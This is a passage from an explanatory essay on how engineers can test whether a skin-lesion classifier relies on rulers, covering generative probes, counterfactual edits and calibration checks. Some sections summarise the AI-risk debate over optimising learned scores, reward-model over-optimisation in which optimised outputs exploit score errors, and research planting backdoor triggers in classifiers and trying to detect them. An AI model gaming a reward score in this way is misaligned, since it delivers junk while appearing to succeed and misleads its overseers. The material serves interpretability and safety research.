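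Even if a classifier's score can only rise as a feature becomes more visible, its scores at the extremes don't determine its scores in between. Suppose the score depends only on how visible a ruler is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and rises from 0 for an invisible ruler to 1 for a fully visible one. A half-visible ruler would score 1 if the score jumped from 0 to 1 at a visibility of 0.01, but 0 if it jumped at 0.99.

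A second theorem shows that for neural networks, we can't even be sure of predicting whether an output is nearer the top or the bottom of the range. The exceptions are very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input, and functions we already know can change only slowly.

The theorems concern worst-case guarantees, so they don't show that optimised pictures are usually misleading. Someone who also has the classifier's scores on real photographs knows its output at far more than two points. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised pictures to suggest ideas, but not to confirm them. The absence of a ruler from an optimised picture is a poor reason to stop checking whether the classifier uses rulers.

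### Which unrealistic inputs are worth testing?

Removing the generator exposes behaviour that realistic pictures don't reveal, but most of it may never matter. Feather and colleagues could make unrecognisable images for every network they tried, so if the engineers found noise that their classifier labels malignant, they would learn little about how it differs from other networks.

A picture can be missing from the data and still be possible. Rulers and labels, for example, appear together only because of how the clinics work. If a new camera stopped printing labels, the clinics would start producing photographs with a ruler alone, and the three rules would score them as 1, 0 and 10. The engineers could easily take such a photograph themselves. By contrast, no photograph can show a lesion with a large area and a tiny diameter. A classifier may respond to that combination of numbers, but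 its response won't cause anyone to be misdiagnosed.

It also matters how often such inputs occur, and an input that was rare in past data can become common if people gain by producing it. The classifier described earlier that responds only when ruler marks cover more than half the picture might receive one such photograph in 100,000. A hospital that takes 20,000 photographs a year would see one about every five years, and a doctor would probably notice that something was wrong. But if a strange string of characters gets an email past a spam filter, spammers have a reason to find that string and send it a million times.

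### A method without a generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) that generative methods explain one black box with another. A change in the edited image may reflect what the generator tends to draw rather than what the classifier responds to. They offer a method with no trained generator, which they say gives "a more direct and transparent view of the classifier's decision boundary".

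The method first uses a program called ReX on images that the classifier has labelled as diseased. ReX covers different parts of an image with a fixed value, usually zero, and looks for a small set of pixels that keeps the label when it covers everything else. In a stricter version, covering those pixels must also change the label. To edit an image labelled healthy, the method then does the following:

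1. Find the diseased image that is closest to it, pixel by pixel.
2. List the different pixel values in the part of that image that ReX selected.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position of the selected part.
4. Move each pixel inside the rectangle gradually towards the nearest value on the list, until the label changes.
5. If the label doesn't change, try a larger rectangle. If it does, smooth the edges of the edited area.

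Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions. With the stricter version, 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin photographs changed label within fairly tight limits on how different the edited image could look. A GAN and a diffusion model did worse within those limits. With looser limits, they changed more of the skin photographs' labels, but often by altering much of the picture. The GAN's edited images were also far more alike than the originals, which supports the complaint that a generator can introduce its own biases. Kelly and colleagues add that shortcuts in the classifier may have increased this similarity.

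Whether the view is more direct depends on what replaced the generator. ReX chooses its pixels by scoring partly blank images, and classifiers can react strongly to blank regions, as Agarwal and Nguyen's freight car example showed. The set of diseased images, the distance measure, the shape of the rectangle and the smoothing also limit which edits the method can find, much as a generator does.

The method could hardly draw a ruler on bare skin, even if the classifier responded strongly to ruler marks. It copies pixel values from the diseased image but not their arrangement. Bare skin has nearly the same value everywhere, so moving each pixel to the nearest copied value produces another nearly even patch, without the alternating light and dark marks a ruler needs.

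Kelly and colleagues' scores don't test for omissions like this. They measure how often the label changes and how close the edited image stays to the original, and an adversarial attack would score very well on both. Kelly and colleagues also didn't plant a feature in a classifier and check whether the method found it, so their results can't show that the method's edits reveal what the classifier mainly uses.

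The method has advantages. It gives the same result every time, and its restrictions are written down, whereas nobody can list everything a trained generator is unable to draw. If a slight change in a small patch switches the classification from "benign" to "malignant", the classifier is sensitive to that change, even if no patient's skin would ever look that way. The engineers can also choose where to put the rectangle. Placing it in the corner where rulers usually lie would show whether a change of skin tone there alters the classification, but they would still need to add a ruler to the image to test its effect.

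## Do ordinary samples predict what the classifier scores highest?

The input that the classifier scores highest may be so strange that no clinic would ever produce it, but a program that searches for high scores will move towards it. In 2022, people who study AI risk disagreed about whether ordinary samples show much about such an input, using computer-generated faces as their example.

### The argument from noses

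In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile. He thought an AI with all our values except a dislike of boredom might prefer a future in which the same perfect moment repeats forever.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objected that this example sets one component of human values to zero and shows little about smaller errors. Faces are also fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks human, but face generators don't leave out noses. Grace wrote that leaving out the nose is the kind of mistake a child makes when drawing a face from memory. She showed eight faces from a website of generated portraits, without picking out good ones, and said that almost none of the site's faces were blatantly misshapen, though she had once seen one made of neon green goo.

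Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Faces and values are both complicated, and removing one component can ruin either.
2. Models trained on many faces make small errors and don't drop whole components.
3. Models trained on many examples of what people value would make similar errors.
4. Small errors in an AI's values would still leave a good future.

Grace presents this as one of several gaps in the case for AI risk, not as proof that AI is safe. She also acknowledges that training might accidentally produce a system that only pretends to have the intended values.

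Noses are an easy test of whether models drop components, because nearly every photograph of a face contains one. The church GAN that Bau and colleagues studied did drop whole objects, such as people and fences, but many photographs of churches don't contain these. A model of human values might likewise learn what matters every day and miss something that matters only in rare situations.

### The most face-like image

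Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the test is whether the most face-like image possible looks human. His reply was a single line. With the reasons that others gave in its defence, the argument is:

1. People want an AI to have a score for outcomes so that it can look for outcomes that score well.
2. A capable AI will therefore find outcomes near the top of the score, which may be far from typical.
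3. The inputs at the top of a learned score tend to look nothing like typical inputs.
4. A score can therefore be accurate on typical inputs and still be a dangerous target.

The evidence about what top-scoring inputs look like depends on how one searches for them. Activation maximisation without a generator easily finds unrecognisable images, but with a trained generator it finds recognisable objects. One participant predicted that the image a GAN's discriminator rates highest would look very strange, but hadn't tried to make one.

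Grace's defenders answered that face generators don't maximise anything when they generate a face. One of them took "most face-like" to mean "most probable". He or she set a GAN's random numbers to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal face. But the most probable output is often not the one people want. The most probable essay under a language model might be a single word. The most probable random numbers also don't necessarily give the most probable image, because a generator can turn a wide range of other random numbers into nearly identical images.

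A better answer was that an AI could plan the way a guided diffusion model draws, by sampling from a model of realistic plans and using the score only to steer. Critics replied that this works by accepting lower scores to keep the plans typical. Weak steering would mostly produce familiar plans, and strong steering would again produce plans that exploit errors in the score. Guidance strength involves the same trade-off in image generation.

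The defenders also pointed out that engineers can keep retraining the scorer as the plans change. That requires someone who can tell good plans from bad ones. Anyone can see whether a picture shows a face, but people judging a complicated plan may mistake a bad one for a good one. A single bad plan could also do serious harm, whereas a website loses nothing by showing one green face in a million.

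### What the noses establish

The two sides were talking about three different things: the generator's distribution p_G, the discriminator's score D, and the image that maximises that score. Noses in the samples are good evidence only about p_G. They prove that the generator can draw noses, and enough samples can show that it rarely omits them. If all eight sampled faces have noses, the generator could still omit the nose up to 31% of the time, using a 95% upper confidence limit. If all of 3,000 faces had noses, the limit would be 0.1%.

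The discriminator's score measures whether an image looks real or generated, not how face-like it is. If the generator is perfect, the best possible discriminator gives every realistic face a score of 0.5. For a noseless face that appears in neither the data nor the samples, the formula given earlier for that discriminator comes to 0/0, so the discriminator could give that face any score without making an error in training. In practice, discriminators probably give low scores to noseless faces early in training, when the generator still produces some. Once the generator stops producing them, further training may change those scores.

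A separate face classifier played no part in training the generator, so noses in the unguided samples are no evidence about it at all.

The highest-scoring image may lack a nose even if the scorer relies on noses. Suppose a scorer gives two points for each eye, one for a nose and one for a mouth, and an image has room for 40 such parts. Removing the nose from an ordinary face lowers its score from 6 to 5, so the scorer relies on noses in ordinary faces. But the highest-scoring image has 40 eyes and no nose, and scores 80.

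Rulers could be missing from the hospital's highest-scoring picture for the same reason.

### How a good score becomes a bad target

Reward models are a practical test of this dispute, because developers train language models to get high scores from them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which too much of this training made the language model's output worse, a problem usually called over-optimisation. It also cites a paper by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that presented scaling laws for over-optimisation, and another paper that found it with both simulated and human annotators.

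A small calculation shows how the score and the true quality can come apart. Suppose a language model's answers have a true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores nearly all of them exactly right. But one answer in 10,000 is a junk string with a true quality of 0 and a score of 2. We draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score. With p = 0.0001 for the share of junk, the expected true quality of that answer is

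$$(1-p)^n \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The first factor is the chance that none of the n answers is junk, and the second is the average quality of the best of n ordinary answers.

| Answers drawn | Average score of the one kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 2.00 | 0.00005 |

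The score rises all the way down the table, while true quality peaks and then collapses. Someone who checked 100 ordinary answers by hand would have a 1% chance of seeing the junk string. They would probably conclude that the reward model was excellent, which would be correct for ordinary answers.

Over-optimisation isn't always this severe. If the reward model's errors are small and evenly spread, stronger selection may keep improving the answers, though by less than the score rises. Ordinary samples are a poor way to tell these cases apart, because the cases differ in answers that rarely appear in such samples.

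### Scoring every one-word answer

When answers are very short, researchers can score all of them instead of sampling. Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed list. Christian and colleagues had ten public reward models score every token in their lists as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The lists held about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, depending on the model, and included code fragments and emoji. Because the models scored every token, rather than only those a generator or search happened to find, the ranking is complete for one-token answers to this question.

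One of the smaller reward models gave its highest scores to words such as "LOVE", "felicity" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for realising that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. The first model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the second gave them mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals".

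Ordinary samples from a language model would probably have missed much of what the reward models scored highest. When Christian and colleagues listed the tokens Google's Gemma models were most likely to produce in reply to the same question, words such as "The" and "A" ranked high on many of the lists. Some versions that had not been trained to follow instructions also gave high probability to "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate", which were not among the reward models' top answers. The comparison is rough because these Gemma models had not been trained against the ten reward models, and because "The" may be the start of a longer answer, whereas the reward models scored each token as a complete one.

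The low scores are especially hard to discover from samples. A language model steered towards high scores would avoid the words for minority groups, but those words would also be rare in unsteered answers to this question, so their absence would not show whether the reward model penalised them. The double rewrites that Reber and colleagues used could test for such a penalty, but only if someone thought to check those words.

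A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model treats the thing named as bad. When Christian and colleagues searched for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens, the word "Jews" appeared in the results for both the "greatest" and the "worst" thing ever. They suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected examples that reward models learn from. If so, the reward model may penalise any mention of these groups, whatever the question.

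### Similar rankings, different winners

Reward models can also agree fairly well overall and still give quite different items the top score. Christian and colleagues used the same ten models to rank more than 7,000 people, things and concepts from a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.55 between pairs of reward models. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

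Agreement with the website's visitors was lower, at 0.29 on average. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the reward models' average rank was 6,591st. The visitors aren't a representative sample of humanity, and they saw pictures that the reward models didn't. Still, all ten models had done well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, so a good result there doesn't guarantee sensible scores for every item.

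### Longer answers

Scoring every possible answer soon becomes impossible as answers get longer. At 10,000 answers a second, scoring all the one-token answers from a list of 256,000 tokens takes 26 seconds. All the two-token answers would take 76 days, and all the three-token answers about 53,000 years.

For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search that repeatedly swaps tokens in a string, using the gradient to choose which swaps to try. With the smallest reward model, the best three-token answer they report for "greatest thing" was "LIFE" with two asterisks before it and a full stop after it. It scored 9.4, compared with about 4.6 for the best single token, so even a complete ranking of single tokens had not shown how high a slightly longer answer could score. The formatting may have contributed to the score, since language models often use asterisks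 to make text bold.

When the search could use about 20 tokens, one of its best answers to "What is the best thing ever?" included the words "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.7. This answer is roughly equivalent to Soares's most face-like image, and it gives each side some support. It mentions "authentic Love", so it is at least partly on topic, but it is barely grammatical, and a language model would be very unlikely to write it unprompted. Showing that the reward model scores such nonsense higher than good writing would also require its score for a fluent answer of similar length. The search may also have missed better answers, since different starting strings led to different results.

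### How the classifier will be used

Grace and Soares can both be right. Realistic generated faces are good evidence that a model can learn a complicated concept from examples without missing its most common parts, but very weak evidence about what would happen if a powerful search optimized for a learned score. The remaining disagreement is about how future AI systems will choose what to do, which generated faces cannot settle.

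If the classifier only reads photographs that clinics take in the usual way, its response to ordinary rulers matters far more to the hospital than its highest-scoring image. Selecting among a few photographs by score changes little. Suppose a nurse takes five photographs of each lesion and keeps the one with the highest malignancy score. If one photograph in 10,000 had a glitch that fooled the classifier, a set of five would include such a photograph about 0.05% of the time.

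The risk is greater if someone uses the score to design something. A camera company might try thousands of image-processing settings and keep the one that makes the classifier label the fewest harmless moles malignant. If the classifier treats ruler marks as a sign that a lesion is benign, the chosen setting might sharpen fine lines in the skin until they resemble tick marks. The classifier would then be more likely to miss real cancers, even though it had handled unprocessed photographs well. A test on ordinary photographs, or on samples from a generator trained on them, could easily miss this problem, so the company would need to check photographs processed with that setting.

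## How can a negative result be tested?

The hospital's engineers can test their generative probe on a classifier with a planted feature, which is a feature that experimenters have deliberately made the classifier respond to. If the probe can't find rulers in a classifier known to use them, the engineers learn little when it finds none in their own.

### Twelve planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 features, or triggers, in a classifier that sorts ordinary photographs into 1,000 classes. For each trigger, they gave a wrong label to a few training pictures that contained it, then trained the classifier for two more passes over the data. Afterwards, the classifier tended to give that wrong label to new pictures containing the trigger.

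| Type of trigger | Example | Training pictures affected | How often it worked on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji makes any picture a "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92% to 98% |
| Style | An elephant-skin texture makes any picture "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82% to 100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes any picture a "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31% to 43% |

Four of the triggers were meant to work on only one class. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet as an orangutan. Planting the triggers lowered the network's accuracy on clean pictures by 2.9 percentage points.

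Casper and colleagues then tried to recover the triggers with nine methods that synthesise pictures. One method, from security research, reconstructs small triggers. Four used activation maximisation without a trained generator, targeting either the output for the wrong class or units inside the network. Another optimised the pixels of a small patch until pasting it onto many pictures produced the wrong class. The remaining three made such patches with an image generator. One of these adjusted the generator's codes, another retrained the generator, and the third used the generator's patches to search for natural pictures that the classifier processes similarly. Each method made 100 pictures per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's objective.

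To find out whether the pictures helped anyone, the researchers surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups saw the pictures from one method each, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For every trigger, people chose from eight options, so random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

On average, no single method led people to the right trigger more than half the time. The three methods that used an image generator were among the best. The security tool and one family of activation maximisation showed no convincing sign of working. The group that saw the output of every method did best overall, but not by a statistically significant margin. Different methods failed on different triggers, in ways that were hard to predict.

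None of the nine methods could generally recover the style triggers. This can't be because the classifier responded to them weakly, since the elephant-skin texture changed its decision on every picture the researchers tried. A feature can therefore completely control a classifier's decision without being recognisable in the pictures these methods generate.

Casper and colleagues caution that their benchmark has only 12 triggers and that the results may depend on how they designed the survey. They also expect real faults to be harder to find than planted ones, because planting a trigger tends to create an unusually strong link between it and the response. They say it is unclear how much a failure on this test should count against a method, and they announced a competition to encourage better methods.

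Heatmap methods, which mark the important parts of an existing picture, did not solve the problem either. Casper and colleagues tested 16 of them on pictures that already contained a patch trigger, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating it. They also cite Denain and Steinhardt's *Auditing visualizations: Transparency methods struggle to detect anomalous behavior* (2022), which compared explanations of clean models with explanations of faulty ones.

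*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mainly compares ways to repair classifiers that have learned known shortcuts. Most of these repairs require knowing first which photographs contain the shortcut. An automated tool called SpRAy is meant to identify those photographs by grouping similar heatmaps, but it performed poorly when the features were complex or when very few photographs broke the usual pattern.

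Delzer and Bender also explain why a run of sensible heatmaps doesn't show that a classifier ignores a shortcut. Many photographs don't contain the shortcut, so the classifier has to judge them by something else. For example, if a photograph of a mole has no ruler in it, its heatmap can't highlight one.

### What a miss rate does to the evidence

Suppose a probe finds a feature with probability s when the classifier uses it, and never reports one that the classifier ignores. A blank result is then more probable if the classifier ignores the feature than if it uses it, by a factor of

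$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

The survey gives a rough value of s. If a share k of people recognised the trigger and the rest guessed among eight options, a success rate of 50% means that k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.5, so k is about 0.43. The table shows how much a blank result would change the belief of someone who started at even odds.

| Chance of finding a feature that is used | Factor in favour of "ignores it" | Confidence that the classifier ignores it |
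|---|---|---|
| 0% (roughly the style triggers) | 1 | 50% |
| 43% (a method at the 50% mark) | 1.75 | 64% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% |
| 95% | 20 | 95% |

The hospital's figure could be higher or lower than 43%. The people in the survey were given a list that included the right answer, and an engineer looking through 200 pictures has no such list. But an engineer who suspects something can test the suspicion on the classifier, which the people in the survey couldn't do. The engineers therefore need to measure s for their own probe.

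### Planting rulers

The engineers could plant rulers as Casper and colleagues planted their triggers. They would add photographs of benign moles with rulers, labeled malignant, to the training data and train a copy of their classifier a little further. They would then check on pairs of real photographs that the ruler raises the copy's score.

Another way is to leave the classifier alone and add the output of a ruler detector to its score:

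$$\text{new log-odds} = \text{old log-odds} + b \cdot d(x)$$

Here d(x) runs from 0 for no ruler to 1 for a clear one, and the engineers choose b. Cohen and colleagues used the same method when they added part of an eyebrow classifier's score to a smile classifier's. This method sets the size of the effect exactly, but a separate detector might give the search a cleaner gradient than a network that learned about rulers during training, so both approaches are worth trying.

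The engineers should plant weak effects as well as strong ones. Suppose the probe finds rulers in 9 of 10 copies when a ruler adds 3 to the log-odds, but in only 2 of 10 when it adds 0.5. If those rates are accurate and each effect starts with a 50% chance of being absent from the real classifier, a negative result raises that chance to 91% for the strong effect but only 56% for the weak one. The engineers could then say that a strong response to rulers is unlikely, but they could conclude almost nothing about a weak one.

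They also need clean copies, which get the same extra training without the false labels. If the probe also finds rulers in the clean copies, it isn't detecting the planted response. This comparison matters most when people judge the pictures by eye, because someone looking for rulers may see one in a straight scratch.

A planted test should also resemble the real problem, as an example from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper extends Bender and Morik's method, which edits one direction at a time in the numbers that a large image model computes from a photograph. The directions come from a public dictionary of 6,144. To rank them, the method fits a simple copy of the classifier and uses it to predict which edits will change the decision. It then turns those edits into pictures and runs the real classifier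 on them. An edit counts only if the decision changes and measuring the picture again confirms a change along the intended direction.

In one test, the training photographs were selected so that a jet of water became a shortcut for telling fireboats from lifeboats. The water-jet direction ranked first. The simple copy predicted that 444 edits along this direction would change the decision. Of these, 109 did so in the real classifier, and 92 also passed the final check. Another direction had 309 predicted changes, but only 4 remained after checking. A ranking based on the simple copy alone would have put this nearly irrelevant direction second.

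The test was easy in one respect, because Bender and colleagues used the dictionary's own water-jet direction to select the training photographs, so the dictionary was certain to contain what the probe had to find. They describe the result as a check on the ranking, not a discovery. The method can't rank a shortcut that has no direction in the dictionary.

When a planted test fails, the engineers know that their blank result is weak evidence, but not why. The generator may be unable to draw rulers, or the search may have missed them. The next few checks help distinguish these two causes.

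### Rulers in the right kind of picture

The unguided batch described earlier shows whether the generator produces rulers at all. For a probe aimed at "malignant", the relevant count is how many malignant-looking pictures contain rulers.

Suppose the generator draws benign-looking and malignant-looking lesions equally often, and puts a ruler beside 4% of the benign-looking ones and none of the others. Although the overall base rate of 2% sounds adequate, guidance towards high malignancy scores will make rulers rarer even if the classifier ignores them, because it mostly selects malignant-looking lesions. Something like this could easily happen, because the class-conditional GAN that Mikołajczyk and colleagues studied drew rulers more often beside benign lesions than malignant ones.

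A dermatologist should sort the pictures, not the hospital's classifier. If the classifier sorted them and gave pictures with rulers a lower malignancy score, it would put those pictures in the benign pile, and the engineers would blame the generator for an effect of the classifier. As explained earlier, an overall coverage score can't replace this count.

If a reasonable number of the malignant-looking pictures contain rulers, that rules out the simplest failure, in which the generator never draws them. But the rulers might be too faint or badly drawn for the classifier to respond to them as it does to real ones.

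### Rebuilding real photographs

To check for that, the engineers can extend the reconstruction test that Bau and colleagues used by running the classifier on both the real photograph and the rebuilt one. The ruler should still be visible in the rebuilt photograph, and the two scores should be about the same.

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, published in October 2026, measure the second part for classifiers of time series such as heartbeats. Their method divides a heartbeat into named regions and describes each region by a few features. A generator can then redraw any region from those features. The residual is the difference between the classifier's log-odds for the real signal x and its average log-odds for versions x̂ that the generator rebuilds with every feature kept:

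$$\rho = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(\hat{x})]$$

A large residual means that the rebuilt signal has lost or gained something the classifier responds to.

The engineers should measure how rebuilding changes the classifier's log-odds of malignancy for photographs with and without rulers. If rebuilding lowers the log-odds by an average of 0.9 for photographs with rulers and 0.1 for similar photographs without them, the generator probably fails to reproduce some property of rulers that matters to the classifier. That would already be some evidence that the classifier uses rulers. If the log-odds fall by 0.9 in both groups, the generator is more likely to be damaging the lesion or the skin.

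A small residual isn't enough by itself. If the classifier ignores rulers, its score will stay the same even when the generator erases them all, so someone also has to check whether the rulers are still in the images.

Some methods make the residual zero by design. Menadjiev and colleagues add a correction that restores whatever the generator failed to reproduce, so the parts of their explanation sum exactly to the classifier's output. This is useful for accounting for the whole output, but the resulting zero is not evidence that the generator is good. The engineers should calculate the residual before any such correction.

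Diffusion models have a similar problem. To edit a given photograph, the software must first find the noise from which the model would produce it. Bender and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One runs the denoising process backwards to a single noisy image, and tends to lose fine detail, such as the tick marks on a ruler. The other stores an extra noise pattern for every step, chosen so that the process reproduces the photograph exactly. With the second technique, a ruler could reappear because the stored noise contains it, even if the model would never generate one from fresh noise. The engineers should use a technique that can fail to reproduce the ruler, or restrict the search to codes the generator would normally use, as Bau and colleagues did in part.

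### Good explanations from a poorly calibrated generator

Rebuilding tests whether the generator can produce a particular picture, while calibration is about whether it produces different possibilities at the right rates. Suppose the engineers blank out the corner of a photograph, have the generator fill it in 100 times, and get a ruler twice. If the generator is well calibrated, about 2% of real photographs with similar surroundings have a ruler there.

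Menadjiev and colleagues tested the calibration of their heartbeat generator and its versions for other kinds of signal. For each real observation held out of training, they calculated the share of the generator's predicted distribution that lay below it. If a generator is well calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the shares and that of an even spread, so 0 is perfect. Their distances ranged from 0.23 to 0.40. A distance of 0.40 could mean, for example, that half of the real values fell below the 10th percentile of their predicted distributions.

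The explanations nevertheless scored well for faithfulness, which measures whether the classifier's output changes most when the generator redraws the regions ranked as important. The correlation for heartbeats was 0.83, higher than for any of the 12 rival methods. Calibration was poor on the kinds of data where faithfulness was highest. Menadjiev and colleagues conclude that good faithfulness scores are weaker evidence of a good generator than they appear.

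The explanation and the test use the same generator, which may be why both can look good together. When the test used a cruder replacement, the correlation for heartbeats fell to 0.37, and on one artificial dataset it fell from 0.87 to −0.18. Menadjiev and colleagues therefore report both versions of the test.

The hospital could run into the same problem. Suppose its generator never draws rulers, and an explanation made with that generator attributes the classifier's output entirely to the lesion. A faithfulness test that redraws parts of the picture with the same generator would never add a ruler either, so it would confirm the explanation even if the classifier also used rulers.

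### Scrambling the classifier

The engineers also need to check that the classifier influenced their 200 pictures. They can replace its trained weights with random numbers, which removes everything it learned about lesions, and run the whole probe again. If the new pictures look just like the original 200, including the ragged borders, then the trained classifier had no visible influence on the originals, and the absence of rulers in them is not evidence about the classifier.

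A network with random weights often gives nearly the same score to every picture. The sampling weight p_C(y|x)^γ is then almost constant, so rejection sampling keeps all kinds of picture about equally often, and rulers should appear at their base rate. If guided diffusion with such a network produces far fewer rulers than that, the sampler is removing them, not the classifier.

The check can miss a faulty sampler, because a scrambled network may influence the pictures less than a trained one. A closer comparison is a second classifier with the same design, trained on the same photographs with the rulers carefully painted out. It can still learn to recognize lesions, but it can't learn anything from rulers. If samples generated with the two classifiers contain rulers at the same rate, that is better evidence that the original classifier does not use rulers than any comparison with random weights.

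If a probe trains a helper network on the classifier, the randomisation check requires retraining the helper on the scrambled classifier. Otherwise the helper will keep using what it learned from the trained one. Menadjiev and colleagues note that the fast version of their method, which learns to imitate the full calculation for one model, would need this retraining. The same applies to the smooth explorer's surrogate and to StylEx's generator.

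If scrambling the trained weights changes the pictures completely, the pictures depend on those weights. But the pictures could still reflect quirks of the weights that are unrelated to any feature a person could name.

### Asking a second network

In their 2025 paper on the smooth explorer, Bender and colleagues check for quirks with a second network that learns to imitate the classifier, as described earlier. The non-adversarial rate is the percentage of successful flips that also flip this second network's prediction. The table gives this rate for four methods, from that paper and from Bender and colleagues' October 2026 paper.

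| Images | Year | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | Smooth explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 2025 | 100.0 | 28.4 | 36.7 | 96.1 |
| Squares | 2026 | 58.4 | 32.7 | 41.1 | 93.4 |
| Blond hair | 2025 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 52.3 | 97.8 |
| Blond hair | 2026 | 32.7 | 19.9 | 28.5 | 96.5 |
| Tumour tissue | 2025 | 29.2 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| Tumour tissue | 2026 | 33.6 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 78.9 |
| Smile, with copyright tag | 2025 | 55.9 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 100.0 |

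ACE's perfect score for squares in 2025 comes from very few successful edits.

The last row, for the portraits with a copyright tag in the corner, is closest to the hospital's problem. DiME flipped 88.5% of those decisions, which would be 177 flips in 200 attempts. Only about 22 of those flips would also work on the second network. An engineer who saw no tag in the 177 edited portraits might feel confident that the classifier ignores the tag, but most of the edits exploited something specific to one network's weights, so they couldn't show which visible features the classifier uses.

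The rates also depend heavily on the classifier. For blond hair, ACE's rate fell from 80% in the 2025 paper to 33% in the 2026 paper. The 2025 classifier started from pre-trained weights and was trained on ordinary data, while the 2026 one was trained from scratch on data in which gender almost always predicted hair colour. The hospital should measure the rate for its own classifier rather than rely on a published figure.

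Even similar set-ups can give different results. On the squares, the smooth explorer flipped both networks in 36% of attempts for Bender and Morik in January 2026, but in 92% in the October paper. Both trained their classifiers from scratch, so training from scratch probably doesn't explain the low January figure. The October paper averages four runs and counts the more confident of two attempts per picture, which may explain some of the difference.

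An edit can pass this check without being meaningful. Bender and colleagues point out in the October paper that a pattern which fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass. They suspect that something similar happens with the smooth explorer. Its rate for blond hair was 96.5%, but the faces in a random selection of its edits often had masks or textures that no real face has.

They put more trust in a measure called gain, which is the share of the classifier's errors on unedited test images that disappears when they retrain it with counterexamples, as described earlier. For blond hair, their own method scored 35.5% and the smooth explorer 23.4%, but on the squares the smooth explorer scored 90.6% and their method 77.0%. Gain is useful for comparing methods, but it can't show that the edits included every feature the classifier uses, because a few good edits may be enough to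 repair the classifier, as they acknowledge.

Using the second network as a check can also lead the engineers to reject a correct result. The network is trained to imitate the classifier's answers on a set of pictures, and if few of these show rulers, it may never learn how the classifier responds to them. An edit that adds a ruler would then change only the classifier's answer, and the engineers would discard the edit as a quirk, so they should look at the rejected edits too.

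### Returning to real photographs

Casper and colleagues point out that a generated patch can change a classifier's decision through something other than what it appears to show. A patch that resembles a strawberry might work because of a faint pattern that nobody notices. One of their methods therefore replaces generated patches with natural pictures and keeps the pictures that still fool the classifier.

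Rulers are easy to get, so the hospital could run a better test by photographing the same lesion twice in the clinic, once with a ruler beside it and once without, keeping the camera and lighting fixed. This doesn't involve a generator, so a generator's omissions and side effects can't affect the result. Testing fifty lesions with three makes of ruler would take some organising but no new software. Pasting rulers into existing photographs, as Winkler and colleagues did with scale bars, is quicker but leaves a small doubt about whether the classifier is responding to the ruler or the pasting.

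Existing photographs are a weaker check. Delzer and Bender note that a held-out test set usually contains the same correlations as the training data, so a classifier that uses rulers can do well on it. The informative photographs are those that break the correlation, such as benign moles with rulers and melanomas without them, and there may be very few.

Bender and colleagues had this problem with a shortcut that nobody had planted. Their ranking suggested that a classifier of railway carriages treated a view down the tracks as a sign of a freight car, and 40 edits supported this. But the real test photographs with tracks included only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars, and the classifier got one of each wrong. With one error in 17, the true error rate for such passenger cars could be anywhere from almost nothing to 29%. Those photographs alone would have given little reason to suspect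 that the classifier relied on the tracks.

The evidence is clearer for the planted water jet. When Bender and colleagues retrained the classifier to ignore the jet and two other irrelevant features, its accuracy on real boats without a jet rose from 93.4% to 98.1%, while its accuracy on boats with a jet rose only from 98.8% to 99.3%. A classifier that had relied on jets should improve in this way, and the comparison doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a generated picture.

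Like any named-feature test, this one covers only the lesions, rulers and cameras that the engineers try.

### The ruler case, step by step

If rulers are the hospital's only concern, it should take the paired photographs first, since they answer the question most directly. The other checks are worth the trouble when the engineers want to use the same probe to look for features they haven't thought of. Rulers then serve as a trial of the probe. Starting from the 200 guided pictures without a ruler, the engineers could proceed in this order:

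1. Count rulers in an unguided batch. Suppose a dermatologist picks out 600 malignant-looking pictures and finds 6 rulers, or 1%. If the classifier ignores rulers, there was then about a 13% chance of seeing none in 200 guided pictures, so the result isn't alarming. If the dermatologist finds none in the 600, the inference stops here, because the generator may be unable to draw rulers beside such lesions. The engineers should train it on more photographs with rulers and start again.
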